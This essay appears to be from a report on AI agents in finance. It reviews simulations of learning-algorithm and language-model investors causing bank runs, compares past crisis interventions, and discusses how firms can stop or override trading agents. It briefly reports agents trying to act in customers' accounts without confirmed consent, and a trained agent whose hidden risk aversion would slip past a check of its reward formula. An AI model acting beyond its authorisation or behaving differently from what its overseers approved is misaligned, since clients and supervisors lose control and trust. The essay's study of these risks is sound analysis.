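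Anand and colleagues found that their Q-learning investors withdrew en masse even in strong conditions. The researchers attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Redeeming always paid a small return, while staying occasionally paid nothing. Each default during training lowered the value the algorithm assigned to staying.

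A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after every try:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate)

Suppose redeeming always pays 95, while staying pays 110 with a 90% chance and nothing otherwise, an average of 99. Suppose also that the algorithm's learning rate, α, is 0.2. If it has correctly learned that staying is worth 99, one default cuts its estimate to 79. Because that is below 95, it switches to redeeming, and while it redeems it learns nothing more about staying. It would need four good results in a row from staying to bring the estimate back above 95. If it tries staying only once in every 20 rounds, that would take about 80 rounds, with a one-in-three chance of another default among the four tries.

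This investor's reward is the payoff alone, so by design it should be risk-neutral, yet it gives up 4 in average payoff to avoid a rare loss. The bond-fund agent could learn the same risk aversion if its training included a crash. A client, firm or regulator who checked only the reward formula would then approve the agent as risk-neutral, even though it sells too readily.

The investors that ran on large language models behaved differently. They redeemed less as conditions improved, and never in strong conditions. In the middle range, however, they failed to coordinate. Some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave, even though the investors were identical and had the same instructions. Anand and colleagues argue that economic theory allows both outcomes in that range and that nothing in the prompt favoured either one, so the models' reasoning could support either expectation.

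The researchers identified those expectations by using a language model to classify the investors' written reasoning. Stated reasons can mislead, but the explanation is more credible because the expectations varied most where theory predicts, and more investors expected others to stay as conditions improved.

The language-model investors acted more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate signal about economic conditions. Their beliefs converged, and they took the same action. The signal gave each investor a reason to favour one expectation over the other, and because all the signals were close to the truth, most pointed the same way. The Q-learning investors didn't respond to the signals. This result casts some doubt on Hall's suggestion that traders might behave more differently if their agents used different data. Greater agreement doesn't always make a market more stable,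 because investors who all receive discouraging signals can all decide to leave.

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) conclude in their full working paper, *Ex Machina*, that the type of AI is a first-order determinant of financial stability. Supervisors who asked two funds only for their risk limits could therefore miss an important difference in the type of AI they use. Anand and colleagues suggest that financial institutions may need to know whether and how their customers use AI tools.

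### Seven models in three crises

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tests a wider range of language models in a set of simulations called FRAIL. In the bank-run version, fifteen depositors decide over twelve rounds whether to stay or withdraw. The bank pays withdrawals first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount. It fails if it can't pay or if it owes more than its remaining assets are worth. In the debt version, eight lenders have loans to one borrower that come due in four waves over seven rounds, and they decide whether to demand repayment or extend the loans. In the crowdfunding version, fifteen backers each have one unit to pledge, and the project can launch only once it has fourteen units.

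Fu and colleagues set the numbers so that the bank, the borrower and the project would all succeed if the agents cooperated but could fail if they didn't. The agents couldn't communicate in the basic version. Each saw its own position and the state of the bank, borrower or project one round earlier.

Fu and colleagues then added three ways for agents to make promises, which the simulation enforced. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder offered to pay participants for binding commitments. In the second, the same party asked for commitments without paying, and participants could leave after one round's notice. In the third, participants formed their own coalition, saw one another's positions and voted on what to tell outsiders. The researchers ran seven models five times in each condition, for 35 runs per cell in the table.

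| Condition | Banks that survived | Borrowers that repaid | Projects that launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 8 of 35 | 6 of 35 | 27 of 35 |
| Paid commitments | 19 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Unpaid agreements | 25 of 35 | 22 of 35 | 30 of 35 |
| Coalitions | 26 of 35 | 20 of 35 | 30 of 35 |

Without promises, 77% of the banks and 83% of the borrowers failed, although nobody had told any agent to cause trouble. Of the 29 borrowers that failed, 26 defaulted before their first assets had matured. Crowdfunding went better because waiting doesn't destroy anything, and a project that fails to launch returns its backers' money.

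The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek's bank survived all five runs without any promises, but its borrower defaulted all five times. Claude Sonnet's bank never survived in the basic version, while its borrower repaid in three runs out of five. A supervisor who approved DeepSeek after the bank test would not have expected its defaults in the debt market. Coalitions saved the bank in all 25 runs with five of the models, but in only one of ten runs with the two GPT models. A safeguard could therefore stop working when a firm changes its model supplier.

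One of those two is listed as GPT-sol, and its bank failed in all five basic runs. If it is the GPT-5.6 Sol that Mikaelson and colleagues found close to risk-neutral in most of their tests, this result is a reason not to use a model's attitude to risk to predict the stability of a market. Even a risk-neutral depositor does best by withdrawing early if it expects a bank run.

### Promises, payments and timing

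Fu and colleagues conclude that communication did more for stability than payment. Payments gave the participants money but strained the bank, borrower or founder that had promised them, because the simulation counted promised payments as debts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the participants' scores rose from 0.40 to 0.69 under paid commitments, while the score of the bank, borrower or founder stayed at about 0.35. Unpaid agreements raised that score to 0.62, and coalitions raised it to 0.67.

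The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of payment, though. Paid commitments allowed no early exit, while the other two did, and a coalition's members could see much more about one another. An agent might have refused the payment because it didn't want to be locked in. A version that varied only the payment, with the same exit rules and information, would measure its effect better.

Timing seems to have mattered in every version. When agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Early promises may have reassured the others, or some models may have been more willing to cooperate and would both promise early and stay anyway. The uncommitted depositors' behaviour supports the first explanation. Their reported chance of withdrawing stayed near 20% in the coalition version but rose towards 53% when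 no promises were possible.

Runs may have been more likely because the agents reported a probability of withdrawing and the simulation drew their action at random from it. One depositor run by Claude Sonnet 5 called the bank stable and gave a 5% chance of withdrawing. If all fifteen depositors reported 5% in every round, about seven would withdraw by the end of the twelfth, even though they all thought the bank was safe. A person who says there is a 5% chance they'll move their savings this month usually means they don't plan to. Random sampling can't easily explain reported probabilities as high as 53%, but a few accidental withdrawals in the first rounds could have made other depositors afraid.

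Fu and colleagues repeated the tests with four of the models under easier and harder conditions. Even under the easier conditions, only 3 of 20 banks survived without promises. Under the harder conditions, coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks, and unpaid agreements saved 16 of 20 borrowers. The main pattern therefore doesn't depend on one set of conditions.

Anand and colleagues' language-model investors never ran when conditions were strong, but the fund could then survive even if everyone left, so they had nothing to fear from one another. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that they were calmer than these depositors. Fu and colleagues chose to study the middle range, where each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, and where Anand and colleagues also found trouble. FRAIL adds repeated rounds, in which each withdrawal weakens the bank and gives the others a new reason to leave.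 Together, the experiments suggest that language models can recognise a safe institution but can't be relied on to keep a vulnerable one going.

### An agent that cares about stability

None of the three kinds of promise in FRAIL works by changing what the agents want. A designer could instead tell each agent to value the bank's survival as well as its client's money, but this instruction would have the least effect when a run seemed most likely.

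Suppose fifteen depositors each have 1 in a bank that fails if six or more of them leave, and that failure costs the other fourteen depositors 5 in total. An agent acting for one depositor determines whether the bank fails only if exactly five of the others leave. If each of the others has a 20% chance of leaving, that happens 8.6% of the time, so the agent saves them 0.43 on average by staying. If each has an 80% chance of leaving, it happens about 0.03% of the time, and staying saves them less than 0.002. Even an agent that valued strangers' money as highly as its client's would therefore have almost no reason to stay for the other depositors' sake once it expected a run.

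An instruction to value stability could still help by changing what agents expect of one another, but only if each agent knew that the others had the same instruction and believed they would follow it under pressure. FRAIL's commitments gave agents that kind of assurance because the simulation certified what they disclosed and blocked withdrawals by anyone still bound by a promise. A line in a private system prompt gives outsiders no such assurance. A regulator that wanted agents to hold during a panic might therefore achieve more with promises that other agents can check than with a goal that only the agent's owner can see.

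### From simulated depositors to real ones

Fu and colleagues say that their results aren't forecasts of real crises. The bank in their experiment can raise cash only by selling assets, while a real bank may be able to borrow from a central bank. Deposit insurance also gives many real customers little reason to join a bank run. FRAIL used the same model for every participant in a run, so it didn't test whether a mixture of models, or of models and people, would be steadier. Five runs per condition are too few to measure any one model's failure rate precisely. A model that fails all five could still have a true failure rate of about 55%.

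Human depositors can also move quickly. Fu and colleagues point to Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023. They did this without autonomous agents, so each of them had to notice the danger, make a decision and give an order.

*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) presents Barr's own view, not that of the Federal Reserve's board. According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr said that an AI agent could spot a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move a customer's money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a run could unfold within minutes, before the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in.

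Barr also reported that large banks were already seeing AI agents try to act in customers' accounts when the banks couldn't confirm the customers' consent. He gave no figures and didn't name the banks. These attempts show that agents are reaching real accounts, but they are a problem of identity and consent, not evidence of a run. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* shows that Barr's concern about runs extends to legitimate agents. Even a bank that verified every agent could lose its deposits in an afternoon.

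*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026), published six weeks before the speech, reports the calmer view that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make it unlikely that an agent will sweep all consumers' deposits out of their banks any time soon. Inertia is a strong protection while people have to move their own money. It becomes weaker once they have authorised an agent, because the agent's instructions then stay in force if they do nothing.

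A run also doesn't need every customer to take part. If a bank can raise cash equal to 15% of its deposits within an hour, agents that control 16% of the deposits can exhaust that cash by withdrawing at once. The share of customers who use agents matters less than the share of deposits those agents control and how closely their triggers match. A few business accounts with large uninsured balances could be enough.

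According to Infobae, Barr asked for safeguards including strict authentication, explicit consent for each specific action and technical limits on what an agent may do. Requiring consent for each action would protect clients from unwanted transfers and slow a run, because a person would have to approve each withdrawal. But it would remove much of the reason for having an agent, and an anxious client can approve a transfer in seconds. A technical limit, such as a cap on how much an agent may move in a day, would hold even if the client panicked. Someone would have to decide how large the cap should be for a client who needs the money to pay wages that week.

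## Who paid for stability in past crises

A cap on how much an agent may withdraw imposes a cost on some clients so that a bank or a market can keep working. Authorities and exchanges have imposed such costs before. In 2020 supervisors stopped banks from paying dividends, and US money market funds had the power to block withdrawals. In 2022 the London Metal Exchange cancelled a morning's nickel trades, and in 2025 crypto exchanges closed customers' profitable positions. No AI agent made these decisions, but each put stability ahead of somebody's return, and we can work out roughly who paid.

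### Bank dividends in 2020

On 27 March 2020 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, recommended that they pay no dividends until at least October. It extended the recommendation in July and in December replaced it with one that allowed small payments. The recommendations weren't binding, but the ECB can restrict individual banks' payouts, so boards had good reason to comply. On 31 March the Bank of England asked the largest UK banks to cancel dividends they had already announced and said it was ready to use its formal powers if they refused, and the banks agreed. The Federal Reserve was more lenient. In June it barred large US banks from buying back their own shares but let them keep paying dividends, as long as these didn't rise or exceed the bank's recent average profit.

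Suppose the bank from the earlier example, which owes 95 and owns bonds worth 100, also has 1 in cash that it planned to pay as a dividend. If the bonds fall to 85, its creditors lose 10 if it has paid the dividend and 9 if it hasn't. If the bonds recover, the shareholders still own the cash. With a 20% chance of the bad case, banning the dividend costs the shareholders 0.2 on average, which the creditors gain. At a bank strong enough to survive the bad case, the ban only delays the shareholders' payment.

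Waiting still hurts someone who lives on dividends. HSBC cancelled a payment of 21 cents a share, about $4.2 billion in all, so a pensioner with 10,000 shares went without $2,100. She could have sold some shares instead, but HSBC's share price fell almost 10% the next day, while the FTSE 100 index of large UK companies fell about 4%. The cancelled payment was worth roughly 4% of the share price, so investors were probably allowing for the loss of later dividends too. HSBC never reinstated the payment. Income investors in the US lost less, although Wells Fargo cut its quarterly dividend from 51 cents to 10 cents.

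Companies that needed loans were among those who gained. *A new tool in the box* (Dautović, Gambacorta and Reghezza, 2023) found that lending to companies was around 2.2 percentage points stronger at banks that followed the ECB's recommendation than at banks it didn't affect. For a bank with €10 billion of company loans, that would be about €220 million. The effect was short-lived, and larger for the small and medium-sized firms that the pandemic had hit hardest. The study found no increase in risk-taking by the banks. Two of the three researchers worked at the ECB, so a replication by outsiders would be welcome. The estimate doesn't cover the British or American restrictions.

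If only weak banks had stopped paying dividends in 2020, depositors could have taken each cancelled dividend as a warning to withdraw their money. This supports the ECB's choice to treat strong and weak banks alike, though shareholders of strong banks can object to it. Dautović and colleagues also consider banks' continued dividend payments during the 2008 crisis perhaps one of the banks' worst governance failures, which weakens the claim that boards should have decided for themselves in 2020.

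The dividend restrictions may make it more expensive for banks to raise the equity that protects their creditors in future. Dautović and colleagues describe the ECB's recommendation as unprecedented, so few investors could have allowed for it when they bought their shares. Investors who now expect supervisors to stop dividends in every crisis may demand a higher return.

### Gates on money market funds

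A prime money market fund lends for short periods to banks and companies, and its investors use it much like a bank account. After investors fled these funds in 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sought to prevent another run with a rule it adopted in 2014, which took effect in October 2016 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). If a fund's weekly liquid assets, meaning cash and holdings it could turn into cash within a week, fell below 30% of its total assets, its board could charge investors a fee to withdraw. The board could also impose a gate, which stopped all withdrawals for up to ten business days.

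An investor who expects a gate has a reason to leave before it closes. Suppose a fund of 100 has 40 in weekly liquid assets and uses them to pay anyone who withdraws. Withdrawals of just over 14 would bring the liquid share down to 30%. A company that keeps its wage money in the fund might lose 2 if a gate closed, but only 0.1 in interest if it left early. It should leave as soon as it sees more than a 5% chance of a gate, even if it is certain that the fund will eventually repay everyone. Funds published their liquid assets every day, so investors could see when a fund was nearing the 30% threshold.

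In March 2020 investors withdrew about 30% of the money in institutional prime funds, which serve companies and other large investors, in roughly two weeks. No fund imposed a gate (a temporary halt on withdrawals), but Li and colleagues found evidence that the possibility of gates and fees made the run worse. According to VoxEU, Hanson, Scharfstein and Sunderam had argued in 2015, before the rule allowing gates and fees took effect, that gates could worsen runs.

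*Preemptive Runs and the Offshore U.S. Dollar Money Market Funds Industry* (2021), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, compares American funds with dollar funds based abroad, which had different rules. The comparison is a way to separate the fear of gates from other fears.

| Type of fund | Price of a share | Gates and fees |
|---|---|---|
| US institutional prime | Moves with the value of the assets | Yes |
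| Offshore, low-volatility | Almost fixed | Yes |
| Offshore, variable-price | Moves with the value of the assets | No |

An almost fixed price rewards investors who leave early, as it did when the bond fund paid departing owners the full 1. If worries about credit or liquidity alone had driven the run, the low-volatility funds should have had the largest outflows, and the other two types should have had similar outflows to each other. If investors were trying to leave before a gate closed, the low-volatility funds should have resembled the American ones. The researchers concluded that large investors did run ahead of the gates. Small investors also withdrew money, but no faster from funds close to the threshold than from other funds.

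The fund industry's trade body, ICI, emphasises a general search for cash, in which investors moved hundreds of billions of dollars into funds that hold government debt. This can explain why investors left prime funds, but not why the threat of a gate affected how many left, so both causes probably contributed.

Investors who left early got their money back, and other people bore much of the cost. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a report that Bank of New York Mellon bought almost $2.2 billion of securities from one of its own funds. BIS's *Investor size, liquidity and prime money market fund stress* reports that funds also sold assets that were less liquid, which may have worsened the cash shortage across the market. The Federal Reserve then lent banks money to buy the funds' assets, with $10 billion of protection from the US Treasury. The banks repaid the loans, so taxpayers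 carried a risk but took no loss. The Cato Institute argues that the 30% threshold, which was designed to calm runs, had made the withdrawals heavier. If so, it helped bring about the rescue.

In July 2023 the SEC removed the gates and the link between fees and the 30% threshold. It now requires funds to keep at least 50% of their assets in weekly liquid form. When net withdrawals from an institutional prime fund exceed 5% in a day, the fund must generally charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets. The charge works like the bond fund's rule of paying departing owners 0.96 instead of 1.

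### The cancelled nickel trades

In early March 2022, some traders on the London Metal Exchange (LME), one of the world's largest commodity markets, had large short positions in nickel, meaning that they would lose money if its price rose. As the price rose, they had to hand over more collateral, known as margin, and any who bought nickel to close their positions pushed the price higher. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the price for delivery in three months more than tripled between Friday 4 March and Tuesday 8 March. The exchange demanded a record $3.5 billion in margin on Friday and $5.1 billion on Monday morning, and several member firms paid late.

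The LME had automatic price bands that rejected orders too far from recent prices. But the staff in Hong Kong who watched the market overnight had learned to treat the bands as protection against typing errors and faulty programs. They believed their most important job was to let "genuine" trades through. When the bands blocked such trades on Tuesday morning, the staff widened them, and at 4.49am, with the price at $60,000 a tonne, they switched them off. The price reached $101,365 at 6.08 and fell back to $80,010 by 6.33. Only senior managers had the authority to suspend the market, and they didn't find out that the bands had been off until about the next day.

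The LME suspended nickel trading at 8.15 and later that day cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight. At a price of $80,000, it would have had to demand about $20 billion in margin, which would probably have caused several members to default. Its rulebook gave it broad power to cancel trades, but a trader who read the rulebook couldn't have predicted that the exchange would cancel a whole morning's trades.

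A trader who sold at $80,010 and could have bought back at Monday's last price of $50,300 would have made about $29,700 a tonne. The cancellation took that profit from the seller and spared the buyer the matching loss. The hedge fund Elliott claimed about $456 million from the LME, and the trading firm Jane Street claimed about $15 million. Macfarlanes' *FCA Fines London Metal Exchange in First Enforcement Action against RIE* reports that the High Court dismissed both claims. Elliott lost an appeal in October 2024. The judges had to decide whether the LME had acted lawfully, which didn't require them to decide whether the sellers should bear the cost.

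The LME also had a stake in the outcome. Its own clearing house stood between every buyer and seller, so it had to honour the trades of any member that defaulted, using its own capital and a fund that all members pay into. If the LME had not cancelled the trades, healthy members might have had to cover the losses of failed ones. The sellers were right that the exchange wasn't a neutral judge, but its concern that losses could have spread was also valid.

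In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900 for poor controls over the previous years. The fine didn't penalise the cancellation, and none of the money went to the sellers. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the LME replied that the FCA had not found that price bands could have prevented the disorder. The FCA attributes much of the price rise to large positions outside the exchange, which the LME couldn't see.

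Even so, the LME could probably have avoided much of the harm to sellers. On Monday its managers discussed capping the nickel price or suspending trading, but decided to wait. If they had kept the market closed that night, the LME would have had no trades to cancel.

The LME has since introduced a daily price limit of 15%. Based on Monday's last price, it would have blocked trades above about $57,800. Traders who needed to close short positions could still have been unable to do so, but they would have known about the limit beforehand. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) describes the cancellation as an opaque intervention that did lasting damage to confidence in the market.

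### Automatic closing on crypto exchanges

Crypto exchanges have a published, automatic rule for sharing out losses that their customers can't pay. The rule applies mainly to perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no end date. Each bet that the price will rise is matched by a bet that it will fall. Traders put up collateral worth only part of their bet, and the exchange tries to close a losing position before the collateral runs out. In a crash it may not find anyone to take over the position in time, so the loss can exceed the collateral. An insurance fund covers the shortfall until the fund is empty. The exchange then closes winning positions on the other side, a step called auto-deleveraging.

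Most large exchanges choose those positions with a formula that BitMEX, a crypto exchange, introduced in 2016. BitMEX multiplies a winning position's percentage profit by its leverage, which is the size of the position divided by the money behind it, and closes the highest scores first. Hyperliquid's *Auto-deleveraging* gives a similar index for Hyperliquid, a largely decentralised exchange:

(mark price / entry price) × (position size / account value)

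The mark price is the exchange's current estimate of what the coin is worth. The formula as written works for long positions. For a short position, a larger profit makes the first ratio smaller, so the exchange would have to invert that ratio to put the most profitable shorts first.

Suppose three traders have short positions of 100 each, and the exchange must close 100 in total. It could use BitMEX's ranking, cut every position by the same percentage, or reduce the most leveraged positions to a common level.

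| | Trader A | Trader B | Trader C | Shortfall if the price then rises 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money behind the position | 50 | 20 | 10 | |
| Leverage | 2 | 5 | 10 | |
| Profit so far | 25% | 12% | 4% | |
| BitMEX score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Position left by the ranking | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Position left by equal percentage cuts | 67 | 67 | 67 | 3.3 |
| Position left by levelling leverage | 100 | 67 | 33 | 0 |

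Under the ranking, the exchange closes B's whole position and leaves C's alone because C has made little profit, even though C's position is the most likely to cause the next shortfall. Campbell and colleagues prove that levelling leverage minimises the exchange's risk of further losses when traders hold separate collateral for a single coin. The problem is harder when one pool of collateral supports bets on several coins, since a position that looks risky by itself may offset another.

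On 10 October 2025, crypto prices crashed, and several exchanges ran short of money to cover losing bets. Hyperliquid's records are public, so researchers know most about what happened there. In *Autodeleveraging*, Chitra (2025) counts about $2.1 billion of liquidations in 12 minutes and 34,983 forced closings across 19,337 accounts. He estimates that the losing traders' shortfall was about $100 million, and that Hyperliquid took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more profit from the winners than it needed to.

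Chitra's first estimate, reported in Protos' *Outdated algorithm caused $650M excess losses on Hyperliquid, report*, was much higher. It treated all the money in a winner's account as available to cover losses. After public criticism, Chitra recalculated using only the winners' profits, because the exchange doesn't take their collateral.

Hyperliquid's founder, Jeff Yan, said forced closings had made users hundreds of millions of dollars by closing their short positions at good prices. He and Chitra may both be right, because they measure different things. Chitra compares the profit that Hyperliquid took with the shortfall it had to cover, while Yan is looking at the price at which traders got out. Campbell and colleagues cite an analysis of the public records which found that many traders whose shorts were closed did well because prices recovered after the crash, though results varied with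 when the positions were closed.

A trader's gain after a position is closed doesn't show that closing it was fair. Suppose she owned one coin and had shorted another unit of it as insurance. If Hyperliquid closed the short at 80 and the coin rebounded to 95, she would gain 15 on the coin she still owned. If the coin fell to 60 instead, she would lose 20, which the short was meant to offset. Like a cautious client whose adviser gambles and wins, she can fairly complain about being exposed to that risk even if she made money.

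### Fairer ways to close positions

*Path-Independent Deleveraging Rules* (Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) tests whether Hyperliquid could have spread the burden more evenly. It examines the first large batch of closings in each of 18 markets. Together, these batches removed about $535 million of short positions, and Hyperliquid closed 12,333 of the 12,378 affected positions in full. The paper replays the batches under other rules that remove the same total from each market, and follows the remaining positions through the price recovery.

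| Rule | Share of the cuts borne by the hardest-hit 10% of positions | Remaining positions that would fall short of required collateral within 24 hours | Loss above the minimum at the 24-hour price peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperliquid's actual closings | 65.5% | 1.18% | $1.10 million |
| Levelling leverage | 54.9% | 0.54% | 0 |
| An intermediate rule | 32.8% | 0.56% | $0.16 million |
| Equal percentage cuts | 10.0% | 1.40% | $1.32 million |

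Equal cuts are the fairest by this measure but the most dangerous for the exchange. The intermediate rule does better than Hyperliquid's closings in every column, so much of the unequal burden in October did not make the exchange any safer. The replay assumes that nobody traded, added collateral or closed a position afterwards, and it covers a single crash, so a different intermediate rule might do better in another one.

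*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (Chitra, Thogiti and colleagues, 2026) divides the crash into 16 rounds of closings. It scores each rule by adding the error in how much profit the rule took to a penalty for concentrating the burden on a few traders. Hyperliquid's rule scored $64.9 million (lower is better). A rule that took the same share of profit from every winner, using only information the exchange had at the start of each round, scored $3.4 million. This replay also holds prices and traders' behaviour fixed. If traders had expected gentler closings, some might have taken larger positions, which might have increased the shortfall.

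An exchange also has its own revenue to protect. Chitra argues that no rule can guarantee the exchange's solvency, its future income and fair treatment of traders at the same time. A rule that quickly restores solvency takes the most from the biggest winners, who are often the customers that pay the most fees.

Hyperliquid had faced a conflict of interest before. Blockworks' *A perp too far* describes an earlier emergency in which the validators, who run its network, delisted a coin and set the price at which everyone had to close their positions. A vault in the exchange's own trading and insurance system ended up with a $700,000 profit. The October closings at least followed a formula that existed before the crash, so nobody could choose the price or the losers that night.

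### Warning, interest and compensation

| Case | Could those who paid have known the rule? | Did the decider have a stake? | Did those who paid get compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank dividends | They knew supervisors had powers over payouts, but not that supervisors would stop dividends at so many banks | Little direct financial stake, though a bank failure would have damaged the supervisors' reputation | No, but the money stayed in banks they partly owned |
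| Money market funds | Yes, the threshold was public | Yes, a gate could cost the fund's manager future business | No fund used a gate, and the public took on risk to stop the run |
| Nickel trades | Only that the LME could cancel trades | Yes, through its clearing house | No |
| Crypto closings | Yes, but a trader's place in the ranking also depended on everyone else's positions | Yes, the closings kept the exchange solvent | They kept profits up to the closing price and got nothing for later gains |

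Advance notice lets people refuse a risk, which is the best argument for publishing a crisis rule. It also lets them avoid the rule, and the effects depend on how they do it. Investors could avoid a gate only by withdrawing, which weakened the fund. A crypto trader can move down the ranking by borrowing less, which makes the exchange safer. But Schlegel and Mamageishvili point out that a trader can also close a position and immediately reopen it. That resets the entry price, so the position shows no profit and drops down the ranking, although it is just as risky as before. They therefore want rules to ignore entry prices.

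People affected by a decision need a reason to trust it when the decision-maker has a stake in the outcome, even though the stake doesn't make the decision wrong. The ECB's financial interest was weak, and researchers could compare the banks affected by its recommendation with those that weren't. The LME was protecting its own clearing house, and nobody can observe the defaults that would have followed if it had let the trades stand. An exchange in that position could at least pay part of the cost. If it had to give the sellers a tenth of their lost profits, it would have a reason to act earlier and cancel fewer trades.

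Not compensating those who paid is easiest to defend when they also had a good chance of benefiting. Bank shareholders kept a claim on the retained cash, and a crypto trader who wins today may lose next time. The nickel sellers got nothing comparable from the cancellation. Some may have benefited from the clearing house staying open, but so did members who had made no such sacrifice.

### Lessons for AI agents

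Small investors in money market funds didn't react to the 30% threshold in 2020, probably because few of them followed their fund's liquid assets. An agent could check that figure for every fund each morning, estimate the chance of a gate, and withdraw the investor's money once that chance passed 5%. If many small investors had such agents, their inattention would no longer protect funds, much as depositors' inertia would no longer protect banks. This is an inference from how people behaved, since no study has yet observed agents facing a real gate.

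The LME's staff in Hong Kong resembled an agent with a badly chosen objective. They worked hard to let genuine trades through, and in doing so removed the only automatic protection against a disorderly market. More effort or skill at the same task wouldn't have helped. The comparison has limits, because a person who sees a price double overnight can telephone a manager without being told to. None of the staff did, but it is easier for an exchange to train people to make that call than to be sure an agent will recognise a situation its training never covered.

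None of these cases tested an agent that gives weight to other people's losses. Supervisors, fund boards and exchanges acted on banks, investors and traders from outside and left them to pursue their own interests. The record is therefore better evidence about caps, fees and forced closings than about writing public aims into a trader's objective. It is also selective, because each of these markets survived, usually with public money or a powerful institution behind it. A market of agents might move too fast for either to help.

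Detailed public data is one advantage of crypto exchanges that other markets could copy. Hyperliquid's data let researchers reconstruct accounts and closings minute by minute, so they could replay its crash under different rules. The LME, by contrast, hadn't kept a reliable record of its price-band settings, and for months it couldn't give the FCA complete answers about them. If a firm recorded its agents' positions, instructions and orders in as much detail as Hyperliquid's data, investigators could estimate who would have paid under another crisis objective.

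## Who may change the objective, and how

On a Monday, the managers of the London Metal Exchange discussed suspending nickel trading. They had the authority to do it but waited until Tuesday, too late to prevent trades that they then cancelled. A firm that runs a bond-fund agent faces a harder problem, because the agent can sell the whole fund before its managers have agreed on who should decide.

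Stopping an agent is also different from changing its objective. If someone switches off the bond-fund agent when it has sold half the bonds, the fund has lost 2 on that half and can still lose 7.5 on the rest, a position nobody chose. A complete change of objective gives the agent a new aim, deals with the trades it has already begun and sets the conditions for returning to the old aim.

| Method | Speed | Who answers for the change | How it can fail | How the normal objective returns |
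|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in advance | Milliseconds | Whoever approved the trigger | It fires at the wrong time, or traders act before it fires | Automatically, once stress falls below a lower threshold |
| Override by the client or firm | Seconds to hours | The person who used it | Panic, absence or a misunderstood command | The override expires or the same person lifts it |
| Two independent approvals | Minutes to hours | Both approvers | One can't be reached, or both trust the same bad data | Both approve the return, or the change expires |
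| Direction by an authority, or a market-wide halt | Seconds if automatic, otherwise hours or days | The authority or exchange | It blocks trades or payments that people need | The authority lifts it, ideally in stages |
| Revision proposed by the system | Minutes | The people who approve it | They accept a one-sided case | On an end date written into the proposal |
| Limited discretion for the system | Milliseconds | The firm that set the limits | Small changes add up to a large one | The setting resets at a fixed time |

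An agent's aims can change without anyone using these methods. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial regulators, warns that agents' actions can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. Suppliers can also update a model at short notice. If a firm requires two signatures to edit the mandate but lets any engineer edit the prompt, it hasn't controlled who can change the objective.

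### Triggers and the race to beat them

Once a firm has tested a trigger on past sell-offs, software outside the model can monitor the stress indicator and switch the agent to its crisis policy, even when no one is awake. Exchanges use similar triggers for whole markets. In the US, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

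China introduced similar circuit breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt at 5% and a closure at 7%. On their fourth day in force, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators withdrew them that evening. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a theoretical model to show how a breaker can pull prices towards its threshold. Investors sell while they can because they fear they won't be able to trade later, much as the threat of gates hastened withdrawals from money market funds. But China's market was already falling, so we can't tell from the closures how much of the selling the breakers caused.

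A designer can weaken this incentive by tightening limits in steps. If the cap on daily sales drops from 30% of a fund to 20% and then 10% as stress rises, investors gain less by selling just before any one threshold. Keeping the thresholds secret would also stop investors from racing to sell before them, but clients couldn't know what they had agreed to.

### Overrides and second approvals

A named person at the firm starts an override by using the order-placement software to cancel the agent's pending orders and block new ones. That person must then decide what to do with the positions the agent already holds. Cancelling orders takes seconds, but finding out what went wrong can take much longer.

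Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in August 2012. It had installed new code on seven of its eight servers, and old code on the eighth was sending a flood of unwanted orders. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the other seven, which made those servers run the old code too, according to a 2013 SEC order. Firms can reduce the risk of making a problem worse in this way by limiting emergency commands to a few that staff have rehearsed.

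A client with a personal agent can override it directly, but an owner of the bond fund, which has one agent for everyone, can only withdraw. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees unresolved questions about liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong. To settle a dispute, a firm has to establish which system started the transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. If someone overrode the system, the firm also needs a record of the original instruction.

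Requiring two people to approve a change protects against one person's panic or fraud. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad changes and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad changes get through, but 19% of good ones fail. If both rely on the same report half the time, and so reach the same verdict, 5.5% of bad changes get through. The approvers should therefore use different data and answer to different managers. A portfolio manager and a risk officer might qualify, but a portfolio manager and her deputy would not.

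The firm could let one person stop the bond fund's agent from placing new orders and require two to change which aim comes first. A rule that let one person make the agent more cautious and required two to make it bolder would be ambiguous, because selling is cautious for the owners but may be dangerous for the market. A stop still leaves the owners exposed to a fall in the bonds, so it should expire after, say, 30 minutes unless a second person renews it.

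### Orders from an authority

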